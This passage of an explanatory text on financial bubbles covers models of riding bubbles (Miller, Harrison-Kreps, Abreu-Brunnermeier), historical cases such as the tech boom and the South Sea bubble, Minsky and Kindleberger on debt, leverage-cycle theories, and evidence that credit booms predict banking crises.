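In all these cases arbitrageurs still push the price in the right direction, but too weakly. A second model that the same four economists published that year is a bigger problem for the standard argument, because in it informed investors buy the overpriced share, and more informed money would make the overpricing worse. The model includes trend-followers, who buy whatever has recently gone up. Suppose good news raises a share's value from 100 to 105. Informed investors know that a bigger rise today will attract more trend-followers tomorrow, so they bid the price up to 110. The trend-followers then buy from them at 115.

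### When only optimists can trade

The economist Edward Miller pointed out in 1977 that a price reflects average opinion only if pessimists can act on their views. Suppose half of investors think a share is worth 120, half think it is worth 80, and the optimists have enough money to buy every share. If the pessimists can't sell short, they can only avoid the share, and the price is 120. More disagreement then means a higher price, even if the average opinion stays at 100.

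Michael Harrison and David Kreps showed in 1978 that the price can rise above what even the most optimistic investor thinks the asset is worth. José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong developed the idea in 2003, attributing the disagreement to overconfidence. Brunnermeier teaches the idea with an example in which two investors, A and B, own equal parts of an asset that will pay 100, 50 or 0 after two periods. Nobody in the example can sell short.

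After one period, either good or bad news will arrive. A and B agree that each is equally likely, but they disagree about what the news will mean. After good news, the asset will pay either 100 or 50. A will put the chance of 100 at 80% and value the asset at 90, while B will put it at 50% and value the asset at 75. After bad news, the asset will pay either 50 or nothing. A will put the chance of 50 at 20% and value the asset at 10, while B will put it at 50% and value the asset at 25.

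If A and B had to keep the asset, both would value it at 50 at the start, because A averages 90 and 10 and B averages 75 and 25. But they can resell it. After good news B can sell to A for 90, and after bad news A can sell to B for 25. An owner can therefore expect the average of 90 and 25, so the price today is 57.5. The extra 7.5 is the value of being able to resell to whoever values the asset more after the news. It would disappear if trading cost 15 or more per unit, because an owner gains only 15 by selling instead of keeping the asset.

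This is a bubble in the full sense, since both investors pay more than they think the asset will ever earn them, and both are reasonable given their beliefs. The model also implies heavy trading, because the asset changes hands whenever opinion shifts. Its weak point is the assumption that short selling is banned. Short selling is legal for most large companies and the fee is small, so the model is better suited to houses, or to the few shares that are hard to borrow, than to a whole stock market. It also cannot explain why investors would buy a share that they are sure is overpriced and could sell short.

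### Waiting for the others to sell

Abreu and Brunnermeier built a model to explain why informed investors do not end a bubble at once. The arbitrageurs in it have no clients, no aversion to risk and no deadline, and together they have enough money to end the bubble whenever they choose. Their only disadvantage is that none of them knows when the others learned of the bubble.

The model begins with genuine good news, such as a new technology. A company's share price starts to grow at a rate g, higher than the risk-free interest rate r, and for a while the company's prospects justify that growth. At some unknown moment, t₀, they no longer do. In the simplest version, fundamental value then grows only at r, but enthusiastic buyers who believe that growth at g is permanent keep the price rising at that rate. The bubble is the widening gap between the price and fundamental value.

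Starting at time t₀, arbitrageurs notice the bubble one after another, at an even pace, over a period of length η. An arbitrageur who notices today knows that t₀ was at most η ago, but not whether she is among the first or the last to notice. No single arbitrageur can move the price. The price crashes to fundamental value when a share κ of them have sold or when the bubble reaches a maximum age, whichever comes first.

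An arbitrageur does not want to sell late, because only the first κ can get out at the high price. Selling early is costly as well, because the price is growing at g while cash earns only r. For each short interval that she waits, she gains the difference, g − r, and runs a risk of losing the bubble's share of the price. She therefore sells when

h × β > g − r

where h is the chance of a crash per unit of time and β is the part of the price that is bubble, and so the fraction that a crash would destroy. Until then she holds as many shares as she can.

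For example, suppose g is 40% a year and r is 5%, both compounded continuously, so that g − r is 0.35. Arbitrageurs take four years to notice the bubble, and half of them must sell to cause a crash. If that never happens, the bubble collapses by itself after five years. While growth is still justified, the chance that it stops being justified (λ) is 10% a year.

An arbitrageur who has just noticed the bubble, and who expects the others to reason as she does, can calculate that h is 0.40 a year and that a crash now would take 63% off the price. Since 0.40 × 0.63 is about 0.25, which is less than 0.35, she holds on. Every month without a crash rules out the earliest dates on which the bubble could have begun. The crash must then come within a shorter period, so h rises. After ten and a half months h reaches 0.55, and she sells because 0.55 × 0.63 is about 0.35.

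The figure of 63% comes from the model's solution, which Levin (2006), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, a set of teaching notes on the paper, derives step by step. When selling ends the bubble, its share of the price at the crash is

β* = (g − r) × (1 − e^(−ληκ)) / λ

or here 0.35 × (1 − e^(−0.2)) / 0.1 = 0.634.

Two years after t₀, half of the arbitrageurs have noticed the mispricing and could end the bubble immediately by selling, but it lasts another ten and a half months. By then the price has risen from 100 to 316, while fundamental value has reached only 115. When the price crashes, 50% of arbitrageurs have sold. Another 22% know that the price is wrong but still hold their shares, and they lose 63%.

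The outcome is very sensitive to κ, the share that must sell:

| Share of arbitrageurs that must sell | Wait between noticing and selling | Time from t₀ to the crash | Price just before the crash (100 at t₀) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 months | 1 year 2 months | 159 | 33% |
| 50% | 10½ months | 2 years 10½ months | 316 | 63% |
| 65% | 2 years | 4 years 7 months | 634 | 80% |
| 70% | 2 years 4 months | 5 years | 739 | 83% |

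In the last row, only 67% of arbitrageurs have sold when the bubble reaches its maximum age, so their selling has no effect on when the crash comes. Arbitrageurs also wait longer when growth is faster, because they have more to gain by staying. If κ is 50%, lowering g from 40% to 25% shortens the wait to three months.

Arbitrageurs as a group profit from failing to coordinate. As Levin points out, their profits come from the enthusiastic buyers, so they would earn less if they could all agree to sell on the day the mispricing began.

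### Why it is not enough for everyone to know

The reasoning from December back to October works only if everyone agrees on a last date. If all the arbitrageurs in this model knew t₀, they would know the latest date on which the bubble could burst. Each would try to sell just before the others, and the bubble would never start. Because they noticed the bubble at different times, each has a different estimate of that date.

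In game theory, a fact is common knowledge only if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In the numerical case, every arbitrageur knows about the bubble after four years. But the last one to notice can't rule out that she was the first, in which case the others will need another four years to notice. Everyone would know that everyone knew only after eight years, and the bubble can't last more than five. If 65% of arbitrageurs have to sell to burst the bubble, the crash comes seven months after the last one has noticed, and during those months every professional in the market is privately certain that the price is wrong.

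A public event can remove some of this uncertainty because everyone sees it at the same time. Abreu and Brunnermeier added random news to the model that was irrelevant to the value of the share. If arbitrageurs expect each other to sell when such news arrives, those who have known about the bubble for long enough do sell. If there are enough of them, the price collapses, and the only visible trigger is a trivial announcement. A sudden fall in the price can have the same effect.

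Sometimes too few arbitrageurs sell after a piece of news to bring the price down. Everyone then learns that the bubble is younger than they had feared. Those who sold on the news buy their shares back, as do some who had sold earlier, and for a while the bubble is less likely to burst than it was before. This may be one reason a market can recover from one scare and collapse after a smaller one a year later.

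A date that everyone knows in advance does not work as a signal to sell, because each arbitrageur would do better by selling the day before. The model also cannot predict which surprises will matter, because if all arbitrageurs expect each other to ignore a piece of news, each does best to ignore it too. Abreu and Brunnermeier recall that trade figures moved share prices in the 1980s, but by the late 1990s investors ignored them and followed Greenspan's remarks.

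### Hedge funds in the internet boom

Brunnermeier and Nagel examined what hedge funds held from 1998 to 2000, using the quarterly reports of holdings that large investors in US shares must file with the SEC. They found usable reports for 53 hedge fund managers. They focused on the fifth of Nasdaq shares with the highest prices relative to sales. These shares, mostly in technology companies, quadrupled in value in about two years, then lost more than half of the gain by the end of 2000.

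In March 2000, when Nasdaq peaked, technology shares made up 31% of the hedge funds' share portfolios, compared with 21% of the whole market. The funds had bought heavily just before the final surge, raising the proportion from 16% to 29% in the third quarter of 1999, while the market's proportion rose only from 14% to 17%.

The reports leave out short positions, so the funds could have been betting against the same shares. Brunnermeier and Nagel therefore estimated the funds' overall exposure from their monthly returns. Most types of fund gained when technology shares beat the market, so their short positions had not cancelled out their holdings. Specialist short sellers were the exception, but they managed only about 0.3% of hedge fund money and did not bet specifically against technology until after July 1999.

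Hedge funds got out of many individual technology shares in time, although they did not leave the sector together before it fell. Technology shares peaked at different dates, and on average the funds' stake in a company was largest one quarter before its shares peaked, at 0.54% of the company's shares. The stake was down to 0.40% by the end of the peak quarter and fell further afterwards. A portfolio that copied the funds' technology holdings each quarter would have beaten similar shares by about 4.5% in the following quarter. The funds' other holdings showed no such advantage.

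The gain is large, but it is weak evidence of skill because it covers only twelve quarters and is about 1.9 times its standard error. The funds also owned only about 0.3% of all US shares, so their trades are a poor guide to what moved the market. *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (Griffin, Harris and colleagues, 2011) covers institutions with far more money, including mutual funds and investment advisers. These institutions bought more of the new technology shares than individuals did up to March 2000, then sold broadly while individuals bought faster. This pattern is closer to the joint sale in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model. But mutual fund managers are judged against the market and their rivals, so many may have held technology shares for fear of falling behind, with no plan to sell before the crash.

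Julian Robertson of Tiger Management, one of the largest hedge fund managers, refused to buy internet shares in 1999, and the returns of his Jaguar fund suggest that it was betting against them. Clients left, and in October he began requiring six months' notice for withdrawals instead of three. The fund still lost about a quarter of its assets to withdrawals in the last three months of the year. In March 2000, just as technology shares began to fall, he announced that he was closing the fund.

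In early 1999, Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran the Quantum Fund for George Soros, also bet on a collapse and lost money. He reversed his position that summer. Soros's firm raised the technology share of its holdings from less than 20% to about 60% in one quarter, and new money came in. Druckenmiller thought the boom had longer to run than it did ("We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth"), so he did not sell in time either, and he resigned in April 2000.

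Tiger's closure fits Shleifer and Vishny's account almost perfectly, and clients put similar pressure on Michael Burry when he bet against US mortgages a few years later. But Omega Advisors, another of the five largest managers in the study, also held few internet shares and stayed in business. Brunnermeier and Nagel compared Tiger with Soros because they had complete records of clients' money for only those two of the five, so the comparison is an illustration and can't show how often funds like Tiger fail.

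### Hoare's Bank in 1720

The South Sea bubble is a clearer case because it includes an informed investor to whom fewer of the usual explanations apply. Hoare's was a young private bank in London's West End, and its daily trading records survive. Temin and Voth (2004) argue in *Riding the South Sea Bubble* that the bank knew a bubble was under way, bought the stock anyway and made a large profit. They found that limits on short selling did not constrain the bank, and neither did conflicts between managers and owners, since the partners were trading for themselves.

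In June 1720 South Sea stock made up 14% of the bank's assets, valued at roughly its purchase price, about a third of the market price. The partners sold while prices were still high. The following year they took more than £27,000 of trading profits out of the bank, about two-thirds of their 1720 capital in it. Temin and Voth conclude that predictable enthusiasm among other investors can keep informed ones from attacking a bubble until some event leads them to act together, which is Abreu and Brunnermeier's mechanism.

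Other investors in the same stock judged the timing less well. Thomas Guy, who used his fortune to found Guy's Hospital, sold his large holding at an average of £420, about half of the later peak, according to the magazine Financial History (2018). He had paid less than a quarter of his selling price, so he still made a large profit. He also sold call options, which gave the buyers the right to buy the stock from him at a fixed price. Although he was right about the bubble, he lost money on the options because they expired about a month too soon.

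Isaac Newton started buying again at almost the same time as Guy finished selling. In Kindleberger's version, which Abreu and Brunnermeier cite, Newton made a profit of £3,500 when he first sold, then lost £20,000 after he bought back in.

### What the riders believed

None of these models can forecast a crash. To get a date from Abreu and Brunnermeier's formula, someone would have to know when the mispricing began, how fast informed investors were noticing it, and how many of them had to sell. Nobody can observe any of these, and small errors in estimating them can change the date a great deal. In the table above, raising κ from 50% to 65% delays the crash by 21 months and doubles the price at the peak.

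In the model, selling also stays invisible until the crash. In a real market, early sellers would push the price down a little, and other investors could use the drop to work out how many had already noticed the bubble. Abreu and Brunnermeier acknowledge that if the price responded exactly to selling, investors could infer t₀ and the uncertainty would disappear. They believe that ordinary noise in prices would hide enough of this information for their main results to hold, which is plausible, but they did not prove it.

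The hedge funds' holdings alone don't show whether they knew they were riding a bubble or simply liked technology shares. Brunnermeier and Nagel argue that they knew, because the funds sold shares in individual companies before those shares fell, and did unusually well only in this sector. But a manager who sincerely believed in the internet, and was good at telling strong companies from weak ones, would have had the same record. The funds also still had a larger share of their portfolios in technology than the market did at the peak, which is easier to explain if some of their managers were optimists. Druckenmiller's remark settles the question for one fund, since it shows he was trying to guess when the bubble would end.

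Whether internet shares were overpriced is also debatable. Brunnermeier and Nagel rely on a calculation by Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson, who found that peak prices made sense only if the average internet company outgrew some of the fastest-growing companies in history while investors required no return for decades. Someone who accepts Pastor and Veronesi's argument about uncertain growth would find those prices less absurd and would not be surprised that informed investors held the shares.

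Hoare's Bank may also be an unrepresentative example. Historians can read its ledgers because it survived, but many London banks failed in those years, and one that mistimed the same trade might have left no records. Complete data make riding a bubble look less profitable. *Credit Provision and Stock Trading*, by Braggion, Frehen and Jerphanion, covers every transaction in the stock of three major British companies during 1720 and shows that people who traded while holding loans made large losses.

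## How debt and rising prices feed each other

Debt affects how long a bubble lasts and how it ends, because borrowers can keep an overpriced asset only while they can make the payments and the lender is willing to renew the loan. Economists have described several ways that borrowing and prices push each other up and later pull each other down. These often occur together, but each can occur alone.

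### Minsky's three kinds of borrower

The American economist Hyman Minsky classified borrowers by comparing their income with the payments they owe. Minsky (1992), in *The Financial Instability Hypothesis*, defined three kinds of finance:

- In hedge finance, the borrower's income covers all payments, both interest and principal.
- In speculative finance, income covers the interest but not the principal, so the borrower needs a new loan when the old one falls due.
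- In Ponzi finance, income does not cover even the interest, so the borrower has to borrow more or sell assets.

Ponzi finance is named after Charles Ponzi, a swindler who paid early investors with later investors' money, but in Minsky's sense it need not involve fraud. Minsky described banks as typical hedge borrowers, which must be a slip, because a bank that constantly has to replace short-term debt is speculative by his own definition.

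A landlord could fall into any of the three groups. Suppose a building costs 2,000 and earns 100 a year in rent after expenses, and loans cost 6% a year.

| | Hedge | Speculative | Ponzi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | 500 | 1,500 | 1,900 |
| Interest this year | 30 | 90 | 114 |
| Principal due | 50 a year for ten years | All of it in three years | All of it in three years |
| Rent left after this year's payments | 20 | 10 | −14 |
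| Return on the landlord's own money if the building's price rises 3% | 8.7% | 14% | 46% |
| Return if the price stays flat | 4.7% | 2% | −14% |

The last two rows help to explain why calm encourages people to borrow more. As long as prices rise by 3% a year, the landlord with the most debt does best, and cautious landlords can see how much profit they are missing. Lenders see few defaults, partly because borrowers who cannot repay can easily refinance. Bankers, whom Minsky called "merchants of debt", profit from inventing new kinds of loans. Borrowed money also pays for construction and equipment, which adds to other firms' profits and makes their debts look safer. Minsky concluded that long periods of prosperity make a stable economy unstable by moving it from hedge finance towards speculative and Ponzi finance.

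A borrower can also move from one group to another without borrowing more. If the interest rate rises to 7% when the speculative landlord refinances, the interest bill becomes 105, more than the rent. Minsky thought this was likely when a central bank raised rates to fight inflation. Borrowers who were short of cash would then have to sell assets, and prices would collapse if many of them sold together.

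Minsky's theory does not specify how much debt is too much, or how long the shift takes. A former student of his, quoted by Time, recalled that Minsky always thought a market collapse was imminent. The S&P 500 stood at 250 when the student took his course, reached 1,500 in 2007, and was still at 735 after the crash. The student also objected that total leverage does not follow the business cycle closely, because crises begin in particular sectors, such as commercial property in 1990 or technology in 2001. This is a good objection to using the theory to forecast a whole economy, but a weaker one to Minsky's account of individual borrowers, which could apply just as well to a single sector.

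### Kindleberger's stages

Kindleberger built Minsky's ideas into a sequence of stages that he used to describe several centuries of crises. In the 2008 edition of his *Manias, Panics, and Crashes*, the sequence starts with a displacement, an outside shock that improves the prospects for profit in at least one important sector. Firms and individuals borrow to take advantage of it. Prices rise, more people buy to resell, and the boom turns into euphoria, or mania. *The Enduring Relevance of "Manias, Panics, and Crashes"* summarises the next step, in which insiders eventually start to take their profits and others notice that prices have peaked. A period of distress may follow, and then panic or "revulsion", when everyone tries to sell.

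Borrowers can get into trouble before prices fall. People who borrowed to buy an asset for a quick gain were counting on its price to rise by more than the interest on their loans. If it rises by less, they lose money and many have to sell. The Ponzi landlord above needs the building to gain 0.7% a year just to offset the extra borrowing.

Critics usually complain that these stages fit any episode once it is over. Kindleberger did not say how long each stage lasts or how much prices must rise before a boom counts as euphoria. He also made some stages optional, writing that distress is "perhaps" followed by panic and panic "perhaps" by a crash. The 19th-century British banker Lord Overstone used a different set of stages, with five between the first improvement and the crisis, and his version fits about as well. Kindleberger also chose his cases because they were crises, so he wrote little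 about displacements that led to nothing.

Kindleberger knew that historians tend to treat each event as unique, but he thought economists were right to look for patterns. His stages are a useful guide to what to examine in a boom. Identifying which stage a boom has reached requires thresholds set in advance, for example for credit growth.

### The balance-sheet loop

Minsky's borrowers get into trouble when their income doesn't cover their debt payments. *Liquidity and Leverage* (Adrian and Shin, 2008) describes a loop that requires only that a financial firm keep its leverage near a target.

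Suppose an investment bank has securities worth 100, debt of 90 and equity of 10, and aims for leverage of 10 to 1. If prices rise by 10%, its securities are worth 110 and its equity doubles to 20, because the debt has not changed. Leverage is now only 5.5 to 1. To return to 10 to 1, the bank needs assets of 200, so it borrows 90 and buys 90 more securities. If prices then fall by 5%, the loop runs in reverse and the bank has to sell, like the indebted investor in the first section:

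| | Securities | Debt | Equity | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 to 1 |
| Prices rise 10% | 110 | 90 | 20 | 5.5 to 1 |
| The bank borrows and buys 90 | 200 | 180 | 20 | 10 to 1 |
| Prices fall 5% | 190 | 180 | 10 | 19 to 1 |
| The bank sells 90 and repays debt | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 to 1 |

At the end, the price is still 4.5% higher than at the start, but the bank has made nothing. If the price had fallen by 10% instead of 5%, it would have ended 1% below its starting level and the bank would have lost all its equity. If the bank had left its debt at 90 after the first rise, it would have had equity of 9 after the 10% fall.

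The loop becomes stronger if the bank's own trades move the price. Suppose each round of buying raises the price by half as much as the rise that prompted it. A first rise of 1% then leads to further rises of 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, and the price ends up about 2% higher. Selling amplifies falls in the same way, and other firms may be unable to buy. Acharya and Viswanathan, in *Leverage, Moral Hazard and Liquidity*, argue that shocks that follow good times seem to cause worse crises because most firms have already borrowed heavily, so few can borrow more to buy what the others need to sell.

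Many financial firms also let their target leverage rise in calm periods. They often set it using Value-at-Risk, an estimate of the loss that they should exceed only rarely, such as 1% of the time. If V is this loss as a fraction of assets, and the firm holds λ of equity for each unit of Value-at-Risk, then

leverage = 1/(λ × V)

With λ = 1, an estimated loss of 10% allows leverage of 10 to 1. If markets become calmer and the estimate drops to 5%, the same rule allows 20 to 1, so a firm with equity of 10 can increase its assets from 100 to 200 without making any profit. In *Financial Intermediary Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, Adrian and Shin derived this kind of behaviour from a model of lending against collateral. Their model explains more exactly than Minsky's account why debt grows in quiet times, because it doesn't require anyone to become more optimistic. Risk therefore builds up while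 measured volatility is low, which Brunnermeier calls the "volatility paradox".

US data from 1963 to 2006 fit the theory for securities dealers, including the large investment banks, which increased their leverage as their assets grew, mainly by borrowing through repo. Commercial banks kept leverage roughly constant. Households' leverage fell when their assets rose in value, as it would if they did not adjust their borrowing. The dealers' pattern does not prove that rising prices caused the borrowing, because any firm that expands mostly with debt will show the same pattern.

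Adrian and Shin also tested whether dealers' borrowing affected markets by trying to predict weekly changes in the VIX, an index of how volatile investors expect US shares to be. The index's past level explained 4.9% of the variation, and adding the growth of dealers' repo borrowing raised this to 9%. The improvement was real but small, and it came from predicting how much investors would pay for protection against volatility, not how volatile shares would be.

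### Down-payments and the marginal buyer

The balance-sheet loop can raise and lower prices even if lenders never change their terms. John Geanakoplos, an economist at Yale, developed a theory of what happens when lenders do change them. In *Managing the Leverage Cycle*, he ranks investors by how much they would pay for an asset. Those willing to pay the most buy first, and the price equals the valuation of the marginal buyer, the last investor needed to buy the whole supply. If lenders accept smaller down payments, each investor can buy more, so fewer investors are needed to buy the whole supply. The marginal buyer is then more optimistic, and the price is higher.

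Suppose a bank sells 100 identical securities to 1,000 investors who each have 10 in cash. The investors value a security at different amounts, spread evenly from 50 to 100. Those who don't buy can lend to those who do.

| Down-payment | Investors needed to buy all the securities | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 667 | 66.7 |
| 20% | 182 | 90.9 |
| 5% | 49 | 97.6 |

The price differs by almost half between the top and bottom rows, although each investor holds the same opinion of the asset in all three. In Geanakoplos's theory, then, the price depends on the down payment as well as on what people think of the asset. The theory cannot establish that 97.6 is a bubble price, because he says he does not believe in a single fundamental value.

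Suppose the down-payment is 20% and bad news lowers everyone's valuation by 5%. If the owners had paid cash, the price would fall by 5%. But they borrowed four-fifths of the price, so a 5% fall costs them a quarter of their own money. They have to sell some securities to less optimistic investors, and the price settles 8% lower. If the news also frightens lenders into demanding a 50% down-payment, the original owners go bankrupt, other investors end up with all the securities, and the price falls by about 23%.

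News that barely changes the average forecast can cause such a jump in down-payments. Simsek (2023) explains in *The Leverage Cycle* that, in the simplest version of the theory, lenders will lend only what the asset would be worth in the worst case. A lender who is sure that a security priced at 100 will never be worth less than 80 will lend 80. If that lender begins to think it could fall to 50, the loan drops to 50, even if such a fall is very unlikely. In slides prepared for the official US inquiry into the financial crisis, Geanakoplos (2010) called this kind of information "scary" bad news because it increases uncertainty and disagreement.

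His main evidence comes from the highest-rated US mortgage securities. An index of their prices fell from 100 in 2007 to 60 in late 2008 and recovered to 80 by the end of 2009, but the loans behind them had lost only about 3% to 6% when he spoke. As prices fell, the average leverage available to buyers of risky mortgage securities in general dropped from 16:1 to 1.2:1. The timing fits his theory, but buyers in 2008 could not know how far governments would go to prevent a depression, so a price of 60 may also have reflected a reasonable fear of much larger losses.

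Simsek cites more direct evidence that worst cases matter. Ma, Paligorova and Peydró compared US banks' forecasts for different cities with their lending there, and found that lending depended on what the banks expected in a bad scenario, not in a normal one. Mian and Sufi found that easier credit worsened the US housing boom by helping a small group of optimists to speculate.

In the theory, leverage raises prices only if pessimists cannot sell short, a condition Geanakoplos states in his slides. The theory therefore has the same limits as Miller's.

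### Losses, margins and markets with few buyers

In Geanakoplos's model, a crash starts with bad news about the asset, but in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, a crash can start even if the asset's fundamental value hasn't changed. When some investors need to sell before others are ready to buy, dealers and hedge funds buy the asset and hold it for a while, mostly with borrowed money. The price stays close to fundamental value when they have plenty of funding, but if they run short, they buy less and sellers have to accept a lower price.

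A fall in price can start two loops. In the loss spiral, traders lose money on what they already own and have to sell, which lowers the price further. In the margin spiral, lenders respond to the price swings by demanding a larger margin, so traders have to sell even if they have lost nothing. In October 1987, for example, the margin on an S&P 500 futures contract rose from $5,000 to $15,000. A trader with $1 million could hold 200 contracts before the increase and 66 after it.

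If lenders know that an asset's price has fallen only because buyers are temporarily scarce, they can safely accept a smaller margin, since the price is likely to recover. The margin spiral occurs when lenders cannot tell a temporary shortage of buyers from bad news about the asset, so the danger is greater for assets that are hard to value.

The model also allows for sudden changes. The same assets and traders can produce a market where trading is easy and margins are low, or one where trading is difficult and margins are high. If traders have little capital to spare, a small loss can push the market from the first state into the second. A market may therefore absorb one loss easily, then become difficult to trade in after another of the same size. Because traders use the same limited capital in many markets, the trouble can also spread to unrelated assets.

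Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite convertible bonds, which investors can exchange for shares. When the hedge funds that usually traded these bonds lost capital, the bonds' prices moved away from fundamental value. This shows the effect of lost capital more clearly than a general crash does, because in a crash news about the economy also pushes prices down. Their model also helps explain why markets seize up more often when prices are falling. Dealers usually own more securities than they have sold short, so they lose capital when prices fall.

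### Did lenders miss the risk, or expect others to bear it?

These loops do not explain why lenders agree to terms that may ruin them. Calomiris notes that output falls by an average of 5.5% in a banking crisis, and that dealing with failed banks has typically cost governments about 16% of a year's national output. He asks why people did not avoid the risk if they could see it beforehand.

Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer argue in their book *A Crisis of Beliefs* (2018) that lenders make honest mistakes. Lenders give too much weight to outcomes that recent news has made more likely and neglect those it has made less likely. In a simple version of the theory,

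lender's forecast = sensible forecast + θ × (sensible forecast − last year's sensible forecast)

where θ measures overreaction. Suppose good news lowers the sensible forecast of loan defaults from 5% to 3%. If θ is 1, lenders expect only 1% and make loans too cheaply. If there is no further news, the sensible forecast stays at 3% the next year and lenders now expect 3% as well. They therefore demand higher interest, although nothing bad has happened.

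Lenders may also ignore unlikely losses. Suppose a security will be worth 100 in good times, 95 in a mild recession and 60 in a severe one. A lender who ignores the severe recession will think a loan of 95 is safe. If a mild recession makes the lender realize that a severe one is possible, the largest loan that seems safe falls to 60, and the down payments in Geanakoplos's theory rise sharply.

The opposing view is that lenders understood the risks and took them because others would bear much of the loss. Economists call this moral hazard. Malz (2019) blames public guarantees, both formal ones and the expectation that governments will rescue "too big to fail" institutions.

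A government guarantee on a bank's debt can make a losing investment profitable for the bank's owners. Leaving interest aside, suppose a bank invests 5 of its own money and 95 that it has borrowed. The investment has a 90% chance of being worth 105 and a 10% chance of being worth 50, so on average it loses 0.5. The owners gain 5 if it succeeds and lose only their 5 if it fails, so on average they gain 4. Without a guarantee, lenders would lose 45 in the bad case and would have to charge an extra 5 in the good case to break even, which would take all of the owners' profit. With a guarantee, lenders have no reason to charge more, and the owners will take the bet even if they understand the odds perfectly. *Minsky Crisis* adds that another boom builds after each rescue, so crises become more frequent and more severe.

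Both theories predict risky lending in a boom and large losses afterwards, so the losses don't show which theory is right. Lenders' written forecasts from the boom would help to distinguish them. If lenders gave the eventual outcome almost no chance, they neglected the risk, but if they described the risk accurately and lent anyway, moral hazard is more likely. Their personal investments would be harder to fake than their forecasts. Bankers who knew that house prices were likely to collapse should have sold their own property and their shares in their banks.

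It would also help to compare lenders that could expect a rescue with those that could not. If unprotected investors bought the same risky debt at the same low interest rates, guarantees cannot be the whole explanation. If lending fell after a government withdrew a guarantee, while forecasts stayed the same, that would support moral hazard. Ma and colleagues found that forecasts of bad scenarios affect lending. This is evidence that beliefs matter, but it does not show that those beliefs were mistaken. Both theories can be right, because a lender with a guarantee has less reason to look for unlikely losses.

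### Slower to start, faster to fall

Debt can delay a correction by funding new buyers. In the example of the 100 securities, cutting the down payment from 20% to 5% raised the price from 90.9 to 97.6 without any good news. Someone who had sold short at 90.9 would have lost money, even if they were right that the price was too high. Easy refinancing also keeps defaults low, so lenders see few signs of trouble until they stop renewing loans.

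This support eventually runs out. Reducing the down payment from 5% to nothing could raise the price only to 100, the highest value any investor puts on the asset. Once lenders stop easing their terms, easier credit no longer pushes the price up, and borrowers who were depending on further gains have to sell.

Debt makes prices fall faster because it can force borrowers to sell. An investor without debt may take months to accept that a price was too high, but one who has borrowed may face a margin call that requires cash the same day. The pressure to sell depends on the type of loan. A fund that borrows overnight through repo can lose its funding the next morning. A homeowner with a 30-year mortgage does not face a margin call when house prices fall, and can wait for years if they can afford the payments. Forced selling can therefore hit mortgage-backed securities well before it reaches most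 houses.

None of these mechanisms determines when a crash will happen, because much depends on when lenders change their minds. If the Ponzi landlord's building stays at 2,000 and the lender keeps renewing the loan and adding the unpaid interest to it, the debt will not exceed the building's value until the seventh year. If the lender refuses to lend any more, the landlord has to find 14 this year or sell.

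## Does credit growth predict crises?

If debt and rising prices push each other up, lending should grow unusually fast before the worst crashes. Economists have looked for this pattern across many countries because any one country has had only a few crises. They usually study banking crises, in which many banks fail or lenders rush to withdraw their money. Share prices can crash without a banking crisis, as they did after 2000.

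Minsky and Kindleberger thought crises follow from earlier booms. Many policymakers disagreed. Tim Geithner, the US Treasury secretary from 2009 to 2013, wrote that crises "cannot be reliably anticipated or preempted".

### Five years of bank lending

Schularick and Taylor (2012), in *Credit Booms Gone Bust*, collected records of bank loans to households and non-financial companies in 14 developed countries from 1870 to 2008, leaving out the world wars. They estimated the chance p of a crisis in a given year from the growth of loans, after inflation, in each of the five years before it:

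ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b₁g₁ + b₂g₂ + b₃g₃ + b₄g₄ + b₅g₅

Here g₁ is loan growth one year earlier, g₂ is loan growth two years earlier, and so on, while a varies by country. Growth two years earlier mattered most. Its coefficient was about 7.1, which means an extra 10 percentage points of growth in that year doubles the odds of a crisis, raising a 4% chance to about 8%. Growth one year earlier had no clear effect, which is consistent with lending surging and then slowing shortly before a crisis.

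In a simpler version of the equation, when loans grew one standard deviation faster over the five years (about 7 percentage points a year), the chance of a crisis rose by 2.8 percentage points. That is a large increase, because the average chance was just under 4% a year.

Schularick and Taylor judged the equation by how well it sorted crisis years from calm ones. The score is the chance that the equation gives a randomly chosen crisis year a higher risk than a randomly chosen calm year. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting would score 1. The equation scored 0.717 on the same crises they had used to estimate it. When they forecast the years after 1983 using only earlier data, it scored 0.646, about two standard errors above 0.5.

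A version that also accounted for the calendar year scored 0.95, because crises tend to hit many countries at once. Forecasters can't use this version because nobody knows in advance which years will have crises, but it shows how much of the risk is international.

Since 1945, loans have also predicted crises better than the money supply, scoring 0.72 compared with 0.66. Banks have increasingly financed their lending with borrowing that does not count as money, so the money supply no longer shows how much they lend.

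### When asset prices rise as well

*Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) used data on 42 countries from 1950 to 2016, including 50 crises. In this sample too, debt growth on its own was a modest guide. When private debt grew one standard deviation faster than usual, the chance of a crisis within three years rose by only 5.3 percentage points.

The signal was much stronger when debt and asset prices had both surged, a combination called the "red zone". A country is in the business red zone if, over three years, business debt has risen by more than about 9% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of a year's output) and share prices have risen by more than about 30% after inflation. It is in the household red zone if household debt has risen by more than 7.6% of GDP and house prices by more than 13.5%. These cut-offs mark the top fifth of debt growth and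 the top third of price growth in the sample.

| Growth over the past three years | Crisis within three years: business debt and share prices | Crisis within three years: household debt and house prices |
|---|---|---|
| Debt and prices both in the middle group | 8% | 3% |
| Prices in the top third, debt in the middle group | 11% | 1% |
| Debt in the top fifth, prices in the middle group | 19% | 13% |
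| Debt in the top fifth and prices in the top third | 45% | 37% |

Greenwood and colleagues put the risk of a crisis at about 40% in the red zone and 7% in normal times. Rising prices alone hardly changed the risk. Countries were in both red zones at once in only 19 country-years, of which 15, including Japan in 1988, were followed by a crisis within three years. But a country usually stays in the red zone for several years in a row, so these 15 country-years preceded only seven crises.

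The cut-offs rely on hindsight because they are calculated from the whole sample. Greenwood and colleagues found a slightly weaker signal when they used only data available at the time. The business red zone then added 34 percentage points to the risk instead of 38, and the household red zone added 24 instead of 30.

Booms abroad also help predict crises. In 2007 Germany was far from both red zones, but about a third of the countries in the sample were in each. Taking the booms abroad into account, Greenwood and colleagues estimated Germany's chance of a crisis within three years at 37%, and one began in 2008.

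### Bubbles with and without debt

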